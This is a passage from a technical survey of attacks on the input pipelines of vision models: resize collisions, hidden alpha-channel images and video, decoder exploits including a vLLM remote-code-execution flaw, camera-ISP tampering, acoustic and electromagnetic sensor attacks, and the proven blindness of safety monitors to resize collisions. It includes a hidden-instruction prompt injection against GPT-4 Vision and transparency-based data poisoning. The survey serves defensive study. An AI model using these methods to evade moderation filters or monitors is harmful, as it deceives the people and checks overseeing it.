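They first applied their test to 20 bicubic configurations, each based on a released model's resizer with stated input and output sizes. They could build pairs for 17, all with ratios of exactly 2, 3, 4 or 6. The test ruled out their construction for the other three, two with a ratio of 1.5 and one with a ratio of 2.5. Four of the 20, including two of the three that were ruled out, used image sizes that differ from the model's default behaviour, so those results don't show whether the construction works on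 those models in normal use.

AliasForge then built 45 pairs for three models, and all 45 produced identical arrays:

| Model | Resizing | Identical pairs | Difference in model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2× | 15 of 15 | Zero for all 8 scored |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2× | 10 of 10 | Zero for all 10 scored |
| VisualPRM-8B | 2× tiles and a 6× thumbnail | 20 of 20 | Not available |

VisualPRM was the hardest case because it receives nine separate tiles as well as a small copy of the whole image. The stripes had to vanish from both, which required changes of up to 140 levels. Cakiroglu and colleagues could not compare the model's scores because it returned invalid numbers in every hardware setting they tried. They also built 24 pairs for the preprocessing of four other models, and all 24 worked.

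None of the 147 controls produced identical arrays. These controls were the 72 rounded solutions, 45 patterns that matched the real stripes in position and strength but were not null vectors, and 30 cases in which the resizer left the image at its original size. The model scores differed in all 18 controls matched to the scored pairs, so insensitivity to stripes does not by itself explain the zeros in the table.

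Ordinary photographs were much less suitable. None of 200 benchmark images had a size that gave a whole-number ratio, so Cakiroglu and colleagues resized them first. Many pixels were also too dark or too bright to change by the required amount. At the stripe strength used in the main test, 48 images yielded an identical pair, but the marks were clearly legible in only eight.

### The limit on later checks

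If *P*(*x*₀) = *P*(*x*₁), any component that reads only the resized array receives the same input for both images. A deterministic component must therefore give the same answer, and one that involves chance, such as a language model that samples its words, must give any particular answer with the same probability for both images. Further reasoning, repeated attempts and majority votes cannot distinguish the images, because they all start from the same array.

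Since the correct answers for such a pair are opposite, a component that answers "yes" with probability *p* is right with probability *p* on one image and 1 − *p* on the other, for an average accuracy of exactly 1/2. If 10 percent of the pairs in a test are of this kind, no system that depends on the resized images can exceed 95 percent accuracy.

The same reasoning applies to a safety monitor, a second network that checks a classifier's resized input and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. If a harmful image and a harmless one resize to the same array, the monitor must raise the alarm equally often for both, so its detection rate on the harmful image equals its false-alarm rate on the harmless one. More training or a larger network would not change this.

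The proof assumes that no other path carries the original image, because a second camera, a full-resolution crop or a monitor placed before the resizer could supply the missing information. It also assumes that the model receives the same text with both images. Cakiroglu and colleagues checked the arrays by comparing digital fingerprints of everything the preprocessing software passed on, including the image dimensions.

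Another path for the image helps only if it preserves the relevant detail. Giving a model a higher-resolution crop from the centre of each image raised its accuracy on 13 of 80 pairs, left it unchanged on 60 and lowered it on seven. Two automatic rules, one based on the model's confidence and the other on a score designed to detect missing information, sent all 80 pairs for more reasoning, even though it was useless.

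### What an attacker would need

An attacker who chooses an image size that gives a convenient resizing ratio could write a message in stripes that people can read but that resizing erases before the image reaches an automatic moderation filter. The file would have to reach the resizer unchanged, because JPEG compression usually alters enough values that resizing no longer erases the message exactly. The attacker would also need to know the resizing method. For example, at a ratio of 2, the changes (1, −3, 3, −1) vanish under Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods but not under its box or Lanczos methods.

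A system could exploit this by giving its monitor a copy made with a different resizer. The two resizers must still share null vectors if the two copies together contain fewer values than the original, although those vectors may not fit in 8-bit pixels. The VisualPRM pairs show that changes can vanish from two copies at once.

Reading the full-size image is a better option, but a monitor that averages the change over the whole image can miss an attack confined to a small area. The stripes in the main test have a mean squared change of 2,000. If they covered a tenth of an otherwise plain image, the average over the whole image would be 200, well below the threshold of about 1,715 that Kim and colleagues used to detect scaling attacks.

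A physical attacker faces much greater obstacles. The pattern would have to pass through the lens, the sensor and the ISP and still produce the right values, with each stripe aligned to a column of pixels. The car's movement alone would spoil the pattern, because the stripes would cover more pixels as the car approached. If a 1928-pixel-wide frame covers 60 degrees, one pixel spans about 1.2 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres, so a stripe one pixel wide at that distance would be two pixels wide at 10 metres. Cakiroglu and colleagues did not attempt an attack through a camera. An attacker who could inject exact frames into the camera cable would avoid these problems, but could also replace the whole scene.

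Sensor noise prevents an exact match, but it does not restore lost detail. Cakiroglu and colleagues' more general result gives the best possible accuracy on a pair as

½ · (1 + *TV*)

*TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the probability distributions of the two images' possible arrays differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If noise hides nearly all of the difference, leaving *TV* at 0.1, the best possible monitor is right 55 percent of the time.

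Resizing can erase fine detail even without an attacker. According to *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026), which examines faint changes meant to protect photographs from AI editing, ideal anti-aliased downscaling removes every pattern too fine for the smaller image to represent. Someone who reviewed the full-size frame after an accident might therefore blame the network for missing a detail it never received. Cakiroglu and colleagues did not measure how often this loss causes errors when there is no attack.

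### Why area scaling does not prevent collisions

A scaling attack on area scaling has to change the average of a whole block, but a collision only has to keep that average the same, which is easy. For example, making one pixel 40 levels brighter and another in the same block 40 levels darker leaves the average unchanged. At a ratio of 4, each block contains 16 pixels, so there are 15 independent ways to change them without changing their average.

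According to Pillow's documentation, its box filter gives every source pixel identical weight. At whole-number ratios, it is the same as area scaling and has the smallest null vectors in the table. Switching to another resizer is not a general defence. Nearest neighbour is even easier to exploit, since any change to a skipped pixel disappears. Bicubic scaling at a ratio of 3.01 rules out the stripes used by AliasForge, but not every collision that rounding might create.

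A resizer can therefore meet both of Quiring and colleagues' security conditions and still discard a difference that matters. Leaving the image at its original size avoids the loss at this step. Some vision-language models do this for images below a set pixel limit, so the stripes reach the network intact.

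## Transparency and file decoding

Even without resizing an image, a vision system can give its network a different picture from the one people see. Some image files contain transparency information, which image viewers use but many vision systems discard. Unlike a scaling attack, an attack that exploits this difference does not require knowing the resizing method or the input size. Faults in image-decoding software can be more serious, because some let an attacker take over the computer.

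### Two pictures in one file

PNG, WebP and several other formats can store an alpha channel. A viewer uses it to blend each pixel with the background colour behind the image:

*e* = α*f* + (1 − α)*b*

Here *f* is the pixel's stored value (in earlier formulas it was the network), *b* is the background and *e* is what a person sees. The opacity α runs from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). Many vision systems drop α and pass *f* to the network.

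An attacker can therefore choose *f* for the network and *e* for people, then solve for α. On a white background, *b* is 255 and the formula becomes

α = (255 − *e*) / (255 − *f*)

Suppose the attacker wants the network to receive a dark grey of 80 and a person to see a light grey of 200. Then α is 55/175, or about 0.31. The image viewer adds 0.31 × 80 (about 25) to 0.69 × 255 (about 175) and displays 200. The attacker repeats this calculation for every pixel.

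A white background can only lighten a pixel, so *e* must be at least as large as *f*. Swapping the two values in the example would require an α of about 3.2, but α cannot exceed 1, the value for a fully opaque pixel. The attacker avoids this problem by darkening the hidden picture and lightening the visible one until their brightness ranges no longer overlap.

Colour is harder to fake because each pixel has one α for all three colour channels. For a person to see orange (255, 200, 100) where the network receives a grey of 80, red needs an α of 0, green 0.31 and blue 0.89. When both colours are grey, all three channels need the same α, so the attack works on greyscale pictures and on grey parts of colour photographs, such as a black-and-white speed-limit sign. It works on other colours only when the two tints are closely matched.

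### How the background can expose the attack

The attacker has to guess the background colour used by the viewing software. In *AlphaDog*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Xia and Chen found that web browsers and file thumbnails generally use white. Apple's Preview uses a grey level of 150, and the Windows 10 Photos app uses a darker grey level of 64.

On a grey background, two pixels that should look the same can look different because their hidden values differ. To reduce this effect, Xia and Chen squeeze the hidden picture into the darkest fifth of the range (0 to 51) and the visible picture into the rest. The table applies the blending formula to a light and a dark visible pixel, each with the darkest and the lightest possible hidden value.

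| Background | Light pixel (200), hidden 0 | Light pixel (200), hidden 51 | Dark pixel (51), hidden 0 | Dark pixel (51), hidden 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (255) | 200 | 200 | 51 | 51 |
| Apple Preview (150) | 118 | 123 | 30 | 51 |
| Windows 10 Photos (64) | 50 | 60 | 13 | 51 |
| Black (0) | 0 | 14 | 0 | 51 |

The hidden picture does not affect the displayed image on a white background. In Windows 10 Photos, it can change a dark pixel by 38 levels, while the visible picture spans only about 51 levels, from 13 to 64, so the hidden picture would probably show through, at least in dark areas.

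Xia and Chen are more optimistic and consider the attack images stealthy on grey backgrounds because the mean squared error stayed below 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is loose, since an error of 0.08 corresponds to a PSNR of only 11 dB. However, much of the error may come from the grey background darkening the whole picture. In their user study, all 20 participants recognised the visible picture and noticed nothing unusual, but Xia and Chen did not report which background the participants saw.

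They also found no solution for a user whose thumbnails have a white background and whose full-size viewer has a black one. They give the iPhone's Photos app as a real example, although their survey lists its background as white.

### The first demonstrations

McKee and Noever described the same weakness a year earlier in *Transparency Attacks* (2024), but they found α by repeated adjustment instead of solving for it directly. They hid a picture of the Apollo 11 mission behind another image and gave the file to 16 models, including GPT-4 Vision, the image generator Midjourney and the object detector YOLOv5. All 16 recognised only the hidden picture.

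They also showed how transparency could poison training data. They trained a classifier on two sets of aeroplane pictures that looked identical in an ordinary viewer, but one set had a mushroom cloud hidden in its colour channels. The classifier learned to separate the two sets with 100 percent accuracy.

A follow-up paper by Noever and McKee (2024), *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems*, describes a file that looked like a portrait of Thomas Edison but contained a hidden written instruction to ignore Edison and tell a joke about a Tesla car. GPT-4 Vision told the joke. This is prompt injection, like the Gemini CLI attack, but it does not require the image to be resized. Another file would look to a person like a satellite view of a motorway, but Google's Gemini described the mushroom cloud hidden in it.

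Both studies consist of individual demonstrations and give no overall success rates. McKee and Noever acknowledged that the attack often failed without manual tuning, particularly when the viewer's background was not light.

### AlphaDog's test of 100 models

Xia and Chen used the direct formula, which took about 13 milliseconds per image on a basic laptop. They made 6,500 attack images: 2,000 PNG files, 4,000 files in four other formats and 500 files for services that handle transparency differently. They tested 80 open-source models, whose image-loading code they could read, and 20 commercial cloud services.

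Of these 100 models, 98 discarded the alpha channel. OpenCV's image-reading function does this by default. TensorFlow and Pillow can load all four channels, but Xia and Chen found that programmers usually keep only the three colour channels.

The reported success rate was 100 percent. In one example, ChatGPT read a speed of 75 miles per hour on a sign that people would see as "20". In another, Amazon's Rekognition service identified a photograph of Joe Biden as Barack Obama with 99.9 percent confidence. PNG files worked with every model, while some models rejected the other formats with an error message.

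This figure is less informative than it looks. The 100 models include several that estimate distances and two that read handwritten digits, so "success" is best understood to mean that the network received the hidden picture. In a system that drops α, that result follows from the code. The comparison of file formats on the cloud services used only one pair of pictures, a cat and a dog.

The other two models blended the image with a fixed background. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, used black. This did not stop the attack, because an attacker can choose *f* and α to produce one pixel value on black and another on white. To show Bard a value of 80 and a person 200, the attacker sets α to 0.53 and *f* to 151. On black, the result is 0.53 × 151, or 80. On white, the background adds another 120, so the person sees 200.

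Google Cloud Vision blended transparent files with white, as most browsers do. Two systems that blend a file with the same background produce the same image, so the attack would work only on people whose viewer uses grey or black. Xia and Chen list these combinations as theoretical because the thumbnails in their survey were all white. The claim that one method defeats all 100 models therefore does not hold for someone viewing the file in an ordinary browser.

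### Hidden video

Some video formats also support transparency, including WebM and Apple ProRes 4444, though the common MP4 format does not. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, adapted the attack to video and called it α-Cloak. Most video players use a black background, which simplifies the formula to

α = *e*/*f*

A black background can only darken a pixel, so the visible video has to be darker than the hidden one. To show a person a pixel value of 80 and give the network 200, the attacker sets α to 0.4. Yi and colleagues kept the visible video in the darkest 40 percent of the brightness range and the hidden video in the rest. Both videos had to be greyscale.

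The researchers tested five object detectors, which locate objects and draw boxes around them, on ten attack videos made from driving footage. They compared each detector's boxes with the labelled objects in 21 candidate videos. The hidden video always matched best, with an average overlap of 44 percent, compared with 8 percent for the visible video. They did not report the overlap for unaltered videos, so it is unclear how much the conversion to a narrower range of greys harmed detection.

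A larger test ran Open-VCLIP, a model that identifies actions in video, on 6,660 attack videos. The model ranked the hidden video's action first in 71.56 percent of cases and among its top five in 90.68 percent. It ranked the visible video's action first in only 0.06 percent. These results are strong, but they don't support the paper's claim of 100 percent success in all experiments. The test of Gemini 2.0 Flash used three examples.

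Cameras do not normally record an alpha channel, so the attacker has to supply a file and cannot use a roadside sign. Both research teams nevertheless warn of danger to self-driving cars. Yi and colleagues imagine someone uploading a video through a cloud service that feeds both a human operator and the car's vision system, which would be an unusual design. Uploaded photographs, stored recordings and training data are more plausible targets.

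### Fixes and vendors' responses

Yi and colleagues recommend blending each frame with black, as most video players do, before passing it to the network. As the Bard example shows, this works only if people see the file on the same background. A service can avoid having to guess the background by blending each upload once, saving the result as an opaque copy, and using that copy both for display and as the network's input.

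Xia and Chen propose a detector that removes the alpha channel from a copy of the file, blends the original with each of 256 shades of grey, and compares the brightness distribution of each blend with that of the copy. An overlap below 5 percent indicates an attack. The detector correctly classified 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 attack images.

The argument that an attacker cannot evade the detector is that increasing the overlap between the two versions would make the hidden picture visible. This holds when the attack replaces the whole picture. But if a manipulated road sign covers 2 percent of an otherwise opaque street scene, the other 98 percent of pixels are identical in both versions, and the overlap is far above the threshold. To catch this attack, the detector would have to examine the grey region separately.

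Xia and Chen reported the problem to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In October 2024, their university's news service said they were working with the three companies to reduce the risk (UTSA Today, 2024). None of the companies appears to have published details of a fix.

The evidence of change is clearer in vLLM, open-source software for running language models, including ones that accept images. By June 2026, it already blended images onto a background if they had an alpha channel. But PNG files can also store transparency in a separate block called tRNS, which marks one colour as transparent or gives an opacity for each colour in a palette. vLLM did not blend these images correctly. According to the project's security advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM*, overlays that an image viewer would hide or soften could become solid in the model's input. A palette of 256 entries would be enough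 to pair each of 16 hidden shades with each of 16 visible ones.

Cameras often store a photograph sideways or upside down, with a tag specifying how to rotate it for display. According to the advisory, vLLM ignored this tag, so a "6" that looked upright to the user could reach the model as a "9". It also loaded only the first frame of an animated image.

vLLM's developers have merged a fix for the transparency weakness that changes only the code that prepares the image. Noever and McKee had argued in 2024 that removing the weakness would require retraining models and changing their structure.

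### Faults in file decoders

Decoders can also contain ordinary programming errors. A decoder typically reads an image's dimensions, reserves memory for the pixels and then fills it. Suppose a file declares an image of 100×100 pixels, so the decoder reserves 30,000 bytes, but the file contains enough data to produce 40,000. A decoder that does not check the length will write the last 10,000 bytes over whatever lies next in memory. This error, called a buffer overflow, may crash the program or let an attacker use a carefully designed file to run their own instructions.

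In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) searched for such errors in machine-learning software, including OpenCV. They used fuzzing, an automated method that makes many small changes to a file and records which versions crash the program. They found two faults that corrupted memory in OpenCV's image-processing code, and judged that one could let an attacker run code and the other could crash the program.

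They also looked for files that produced a wrong answer without a crash, which fuzzing tools normally miss. They modified a face-detection program to crash whenever it found no face, and hid genuine decoding crashes from the fuzzing tool. Starting with a portrait, the tool tried 10.1 million variations and produced a JPEG that OpenCV displayed only in part. The face detector found no face in it, while Google Photos showed the person clearly. The method worked in five out of five trials.

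Decoders often produce slightly different pixel values from the same file, usually without consequence, but here the difference removed a face. Because the fault was in the decoder, the file's effect did not depend on what the face detector had learned.

Stevens and colleagues suggested defending against crashes by opening each file with Pillow first and rejecting it if Pillow reported an error. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, seven (0.22 percent, misprinted in the paper as 0.0022 percent) passed this check. The check did not reject the partly displayed portraits, because they were correctly formatted JPEG files.

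Developers took memory faults more seriously than faults that only changed a program's predictions or groupings. The memory faults in OpenCV received entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The latter did not, and developers marked many of them "WONTFIX". The 2026 transparency and orientation problem in vLLM did receive an entry, although it only changes the model's input. MITRE's *Vllm* (2026) rates its severity at 4.8 out of 10.

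### A decoder attack on a model server

Another vLLM vulnerability from 2026 shows how much damage a decoder fault can do. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an attacker could run commands on a server by combining two faults:

1. The attacker sends an invalid image. Pillow reports an error, and vLLM returns the message to the attacker, including an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make them harder to attack. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* estimates that the leak reduces the number of possibilities from four billion to about eight.
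2. The attacker sends a link to a malicious video. OpenCV passes it to a decoder for the JPEG 2000 format, which writes past the end of its reserved memory. Because the attacker now has a good idea of the program's location, the overflow can make the server run the attacker's commands.

The attack affected only servers running a video model. A default installation did not require a password, and the attack could also work on servers that required an access key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw "Critical" because an attacker could take full control without logging in or needing a user to do anything. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

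An attacker with this much control does not need a hidden picture, because they could replace the preprocessing, the network or its outputs, and could steal other data on the server.

Checking files with a second decoder, as Stevens and colleagues suggested, also gives attackers a second program to target. In 2026, Pillow had a fault in its decoder for FITS, a format used mainly in astronomy. A crafted file could make the decoder use up the computer's memory, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Pillow*. A service that needs only JPEG and PNG files can avoid this risk by refusing all other formats before it calls a decoder. Running the decoder for the accepted formats in an isolated process limits what an attacker can reach, but it does not guarantee that the decoded picture matches the one people see.

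## Processing inside the camera

Transparency and decoder attacks rely on a crafted file, which a live camera does not take as input. An attacker may still be able to alter the raw data that enters the camera's ISP, or disturb the camera so that one of its own corrections damages the image. Attacks on the sensor itself act before these steps. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2021), for example, used flickering light to attack the sensor.

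### From raw readings to a colour image

An ISP usually begins by subtracting the small signal that the sensor gives in complete darkness and replacing the readings of defective pixels. *Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) describes the typical sequence that follows: white balance, demosaicing, denoising, colour and tone correction, and compression. The order varies between cameras, and manufacturers often keep the exact methods secret.

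Demosaicing fills in the two missing colours at every pixel. Suppose a camera photographs a plain grey wall, so that every raw reading is 100, and an attacker raises one red reading to 180:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Blue 100 | Green 100 | Blue 100 |
| Row 2 | Green 100 | **Red 180** | Green 100 |
| Row 3 | Blue 100 | Green 100 | Blue 100 |

A simple ISP estimates the missing red value at a green pixel by averaging the two nearest red readings, and at a blue pixel by averaging the four nearest. The other red readings are all 100, so the finished image has these red values:

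| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 120 | 140 | 120 |
| Row 2 | 140 | **180** | 140 |
| Row 3 | 120 | 140 | 120 |

One altered reading has changed nine pixels. Green and blue are still 100 everywhere, so the wall now has a small reddish spot. An altered green reading would change only five pixels, because green filters are closer together.

A defective-pixel check on the raw data would probably have removed the spot, since its reading of 180 is well above the surrounding red readings of 100. After demosaicing, the spot fades into its neighbours, and a denoising filter may preserve it as if it were real detail.

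White balance multiplies each colour by a factor to remove the tint of the light. According to *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), most cameras use the grey-world method, which assumes that the colours of a scene average out to grey. If the averages are 80 for red, 120 for green and 100 for blue, the ISP multiplies red by 1.5 and blue by 1.2. If an attacker changes a red reading by 80, the corrected value therefore changes by 120.

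The tone curve brightens dark areas more than light ones. A common curve raises a value of 10 (out of 255) to about 59 and a value of 20 to about 80, which more than doubles the difference between them. The same curve moves 200 and 210 to about 228 and 233, which halves the difference. A change of a given size therefore has more effect when an attacker makes it in dark areas. Compression comes last and discards some of the fine variation that remains.

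### Attacks aimed at one camera

Because ISPs differ in these details, one camera's ISP can remove a change to the raw data that another's preserves. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) used this in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* to build adversarial examples that fool a classifier when its images are processed by one ISP but not by others.

A white-box attack needs to calculate how each raw reading affects the answer. This is straightforward for a neural network but impossible for a commercial ISP whose workings are secret. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the ISP:

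1. They ran raw images through the real ISP and recorded the colour images it produced.
2. They trained the stand-in network to produce the same colour images from the same raw data.
3. They used the stand-in to calculate trial attacks on the images they wanted to alter, ran these attacks through the real ISP, and trained the stand-in further on the results.
4. They calculated the final attack on the improved stand-in and tested it on the real ISP.

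The third step made a large difference. The first stand-in produced images that looked right, but attacks calculated on it often failed on the real image signal processor (ISP). A stand-in can match an ISP's output on ordinary pictures without matching its response to small, unusual changes.

To spare other cameras, the attacker adds them to the calculation. Let *h* be the ISP under attack, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on the ISPs to spare, *f* the classifier, *x* the raw image and *t* the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a small change *δ* that minimises

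loss(*f*(*h*(*x* + *δ*)), *t*) + Σᵢ loss(*f*(*h*ᵢ(*x* + *δ*)), *f*(*h*ᵢ(*x*)))

The first term is small when the output for the attacked camera is wrong, and each remaining term is small when the output for a spared camera is unchanged. The calculation uses stand-ins for all the real ISPs and takes 30 small steps per image.

The tests covered two commercial chips, the ARM Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two simple software ISPs, one that only performed demosaicing and one that also applied a smoothing filter. Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor and photographed them with an industrial camera on a tripod. They altered the raw images, processed them with each ISP, and resized the results to 224×224 for the classifier. The table shows how often the attack produced the chosen wrong answer on its intended ISP and the range of error rates it caused on the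 other three.

| Intended ISP | Ordinary attack: success | Ordinary attack: errors on others | Sparing attack: success | Sparing attack: errors on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali-C71 | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 0–4.8% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 0–4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 0–4.8% |

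The attack lost almost no effectiveness when it was designed to spare the other cameras. It could easily target one software ISP and spare the other, even though the two differ only in one filter. The ordinary attack on the smoothing version also fooled the plain version 94.3 percent of the time, but the attack designed to spare the plain version never fooled it. However, the attacker needs access to every ISP that the attack should spare. For a camera left out of the calculation, the ordinary attack's error rates are probably a better guide to how often the attack would succeed.

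Phan and colleagues call this a physical attack, but the only physical step was photographing the monitor. They added *δ* to the raw data digitally. A real attacker would need compromised camera software or a device on a cable that carries raw data, and could use that access to replace the whole picture. A faint change would mainly help the attacker avoid notice, because an investigator who replayed the same raw data through an ISP that the attack did not target would get a correct classification.

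A second experiment came closer to a real attack. Phan and colleagues altered the pictures on the monitor to target a particular lens, using a stand-in for the entire chain from the screen to the finished colour image. They compared a commercial lens with a custom three-element lens, both feeding the same Mali-C71 chip. The attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time on the intended lens and caused errors on the other less than 10 percent of the time. They suggest that it exploits differences in how well the two lenses transmit detail of a given fineness.

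The attacker needs no access to the camera but must control what it photographs. The monitor stood directly in front of the camera at a fixed distance, whereas a moving car's camera would capture a roadside screen at a constantly changing size and angle.

### Scaling attacks in raw data

Li and Chen combined an attack on the ISP with a scaling attack. They altered raw data so that the ISP would turn it into an attack image, which a resizer would then turn into the target. The calculation is similar to the one in the original scaling attack, but it includes the ISP before the resizer and adds a weight *c*. A larger *c* brings the output image closer to the target but makes the tampering easier to see.

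Demosaicing makes a scaling attack harder to hide. To set all three colours of one pixel, an attacker has to control up to nine raw readings, and with simple demosaicing these readings affect a block of 5×5 pixels. In one test, Li and Chen shrank a 2736×1824 raw image by a factor of 3.8. The resizer's sampling positions were less than four pixels apart, so the 5×5 blocks around them overlapped. The changes could therefore reach nearly every pixel, whereas an ordinary scaling attack at this ratio leaves most pixels untouched.

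Li and Chen tested two simple software ISPs with 86 raw photographs from a Canon camera. They then tested OpenISP, a more complete open-source program for which they trained a stand-in. At their recommended setting of *c*, the classifier gave the output image the same label as the target in every test, including those of OpenISP with 100 altered raw images and OpenCV's nearest-neighbour and bicubic scaling.

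The evidence that people would miss the tampering is much weaker. Li and Chen measured the difference from the original raw data instead of asking people what they saw. They set a limit of 0.025, which two of the five bicubic results for OpenISP exceeded. Their formula suggests that the measure is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, the limit corresponds to a PSNR of 16 dB, and Quiring and colleagues counted a scaling attack as a failure if its PSNR was below 15 dB.

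The attacker must also be able to edit raw data. Li and Chen point out that people are less likely to notice changes in raw data because it is unsuitable for viewing. This could matter for a company that stores raw recordings and later converts them into training images. It matters less for services that accept uploads, such as the Baidu animal classifier that Li and Chen also fooled, because someone who can upload a finished picture does not need to attack an ISP first.

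Filtering the raw data with an average or median filter reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but it also stopped the classifier from recognising some of the original pictures. Li and Chen did not test an attacker who adapted the attack to the filters. A safer resizing method, such as area scaling, should also help.

### Sound that misleads an image stabiliser

Many cameras contain a stabiliser that reduces blur from shaking. A gyroscope measures rotation and an accelerometer measures changes in speed. The camera then shifts the lens or sensor in the opposite direction, or corrects the image in software. If the motion readings are false, the correction blurs an otherwise sharp picture.

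In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound to produce false readings from the motion sensors. These sensors contain tiny moving masses that resonate with sound at the right frequency. The sensor's electronics sample this vibration at regular intervals. If the sound frequency is close to a multiple of the sampling rate, each sample catches the mass at nearly the same point in its swing, and the rapid vibration looks like steady motion. This is aliasing, the same effect as in a scaling attack, but in time instead of space.

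The blur depends on the gyroscope's false reading and the exposure time. If the false reading is a rotation of ω radians per second around the camera's viewing direction and the exposure lasts *T* seconds, the stabiliser turns the image by ω*T* radians. At 0.5 radians per second and a 1/30-second exposure, a point 500 pixels from the centre smears across about eight pixels.

Ji and colleagues simulated different false motions on a picture of the scene to find a blur that made an object detector fail. The search used only the detector's detections and confidence scores. In simulations on 400 driving images, they could hide any detected object from all five detectors they tried, including the one in Baidu's Apollo self-driving software. Making a detector report a particular object that was not there was much harder, with average success rates of 17 to 46 percent depending on the detector and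 image collection.

For the road test, the researchers mounted a Samsung S20 phone in an Audi Q3 to stand in for a car camera. An ultrasonic speaker about 10 centimetres from the phone emitted sound at 8 to 10 watts while they drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h. They recorded 12 five-second videos in four types of location and ran the Faster R-CNN detector on all 1,800 frames.

| Aim | Average success | Range across locations |
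|---|---|---|
| Hide a person or car | 98.3% | 95.2–100% |
| Create a chosen object | 43.7% | 17.1–75.7% |
| Change one object into another | 43.1% | 15.0–81.4% |

These averages are less certain than they would be with 1,800 independent frames, because frames from the same video are very similar and each aim had only four separate trials.

In a separate test, 10 watts was enough to produce a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second from 1.1 metres away. Sound pressure is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so a speaker 5.5 metres away would need about 250 watts, plus more to make up for the ultrasound that the air absorbs. An attacker would therefore do better to hide a speaker in or on the car than to stand at the roadside. Ji and colleagues also suggest taking over a speaker that the car already has.

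The researchers did not test the built-in cameras of a self-driving car and say it is unclear which current products are at risk. A camera without a motion-based stabiliser is immune to this acoustic attack. For cameras that have one, they propose soundproofing the motion sensors, filtering out signals at frequencies that real movement cannot produce, and using a microphone to detect the attack. A longer account, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2024), reported that the attack also affects two lane detectors.

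More recently, *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera without a stabiliser, the Logitech C930e webcam. Tones of up to 200 Hz shook the webcam while it filmed 100 photographs on a monitor. At 20 to 30 Hz and 155 to 180 Hz, the detection rate of the object detector YOLO11 fell by nearly 10 percent. The sound moved parts of the camera itself, probably including the light, loosely held lens that it uses to focus, rather than causing a correction step to fail.

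Low tones lose less energy in air than ultrasound and bend around obstacles more easily, so Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues expect them to work from further away. Their experiment cannot confirm this because they fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker, so the vibrations reached it directly. The 2026 result shows that simpler cameras are also vulnerable, but the effect is much weaker and its range is unknown.

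### Interference between the sensor and the ISP

Jiang and colleagues attacked the connection that carries raw data to the image signal processor. The usual standard, MIPI CSI-2, sends an image one line at a time and includes an error-detecting code with each line. A strong electromagnetic pulse near the wires can corrupt a line. On a Raspberry Pi computer, the receiver discards a corrupted line and writes the next one in its place.

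This error handling does far more harm than the lost line alone would. Lines in the Bayer pattern alternate between blue-green and green-red. When one line is missing, all the lines below it move up by one, and the ISP treats their green readings as red or blue, and their red and blue readings as green. A leaf with red, green and blue values of 40, 120 and 40 becomes 120, 40 and 120, which is purple. Grey objects keep their colour because their three values are equal.

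Losing a second line restores the colour order, so two pulses produce a purple or green band across the picture. The time of the first pulse sets the top of the band, and the interval between pulses sets its height. In a camera that records 30 frames per second, pulses 16.7 milliseconds apart give a band half the height of the frame. To time the pulses, Jiang and colleagues used a probe that picked up the faint signals leaking from the camera at the start of each frame.

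The lost lines also leave the new frame too short, so the bottom of the memory area still holds lines from an earlier frame. The ISP processes them as part of the new one. If the pulse destroys a frame's end marker, lines from the following frame can appear instead. Both effects are hard to see when only a few lines are missing.

The laboratory equipment consisted of a signal generator, a power amplifier and a magnetic probe. The attack worked on all eight cameras, but only at very short distances:

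| Camera | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3B+ with camera module | 82 mm |
| Arduino MKR Vidor 4000 | 80 mm |
| ASUS Tinker Board 2 | 78 mm |
| Blackview dashcam | 75 mm |
| 360 M320 dashcam | 40 mm |
| Xiaomi Dafang security camera | 32 mm |
| Google Pixel phone | 18 mm |
| Baidu Dumu access-control camera | 15 mm |

The first three were development kits with exposed electronics, and the other five were in sealed cases. A directional antenna increased the range to just over 30 centimetres.

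Jiang and colleagues pointed three of the cameras at 100 driving images on a monitor and added one band to each recording. The attack's average success rates against four object detectors ranged from 82.7 to 98.5 percent. They counted the attack as successful if at least one object disappeared, appeared or changed class, and a street scene offers many chances for that. The attacker could not choose which object to affect. Against two face detectors, the attack changed the number of faces detected in 76.3 and 80.4 percent of cases.

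They also tried to control the result by simulating different bands in advance and picking one that should cause a particular error. This worked in a few examples under ideal conditions. In practice, the camera's constant adjustments to exposure and sensitivity changed the band's colours, and small colour differences could change the detector's output.

The short range does not rule out an attack on a parked car. Jiang and colleagues built a battery-powered version, controlled remotely over Bluetooth, that was less than 15 centimetres long and cost under $40. They attached it to the back of a Blackview dashcam in a car, as someone might do during a car wash or a service. In the resulting images, Faster R-CNN missed cars, reported a person who was not there and mistook a car for a truck. They gave no success rates for this test, and none of the eight cameras was part of a driver-assistance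 system.

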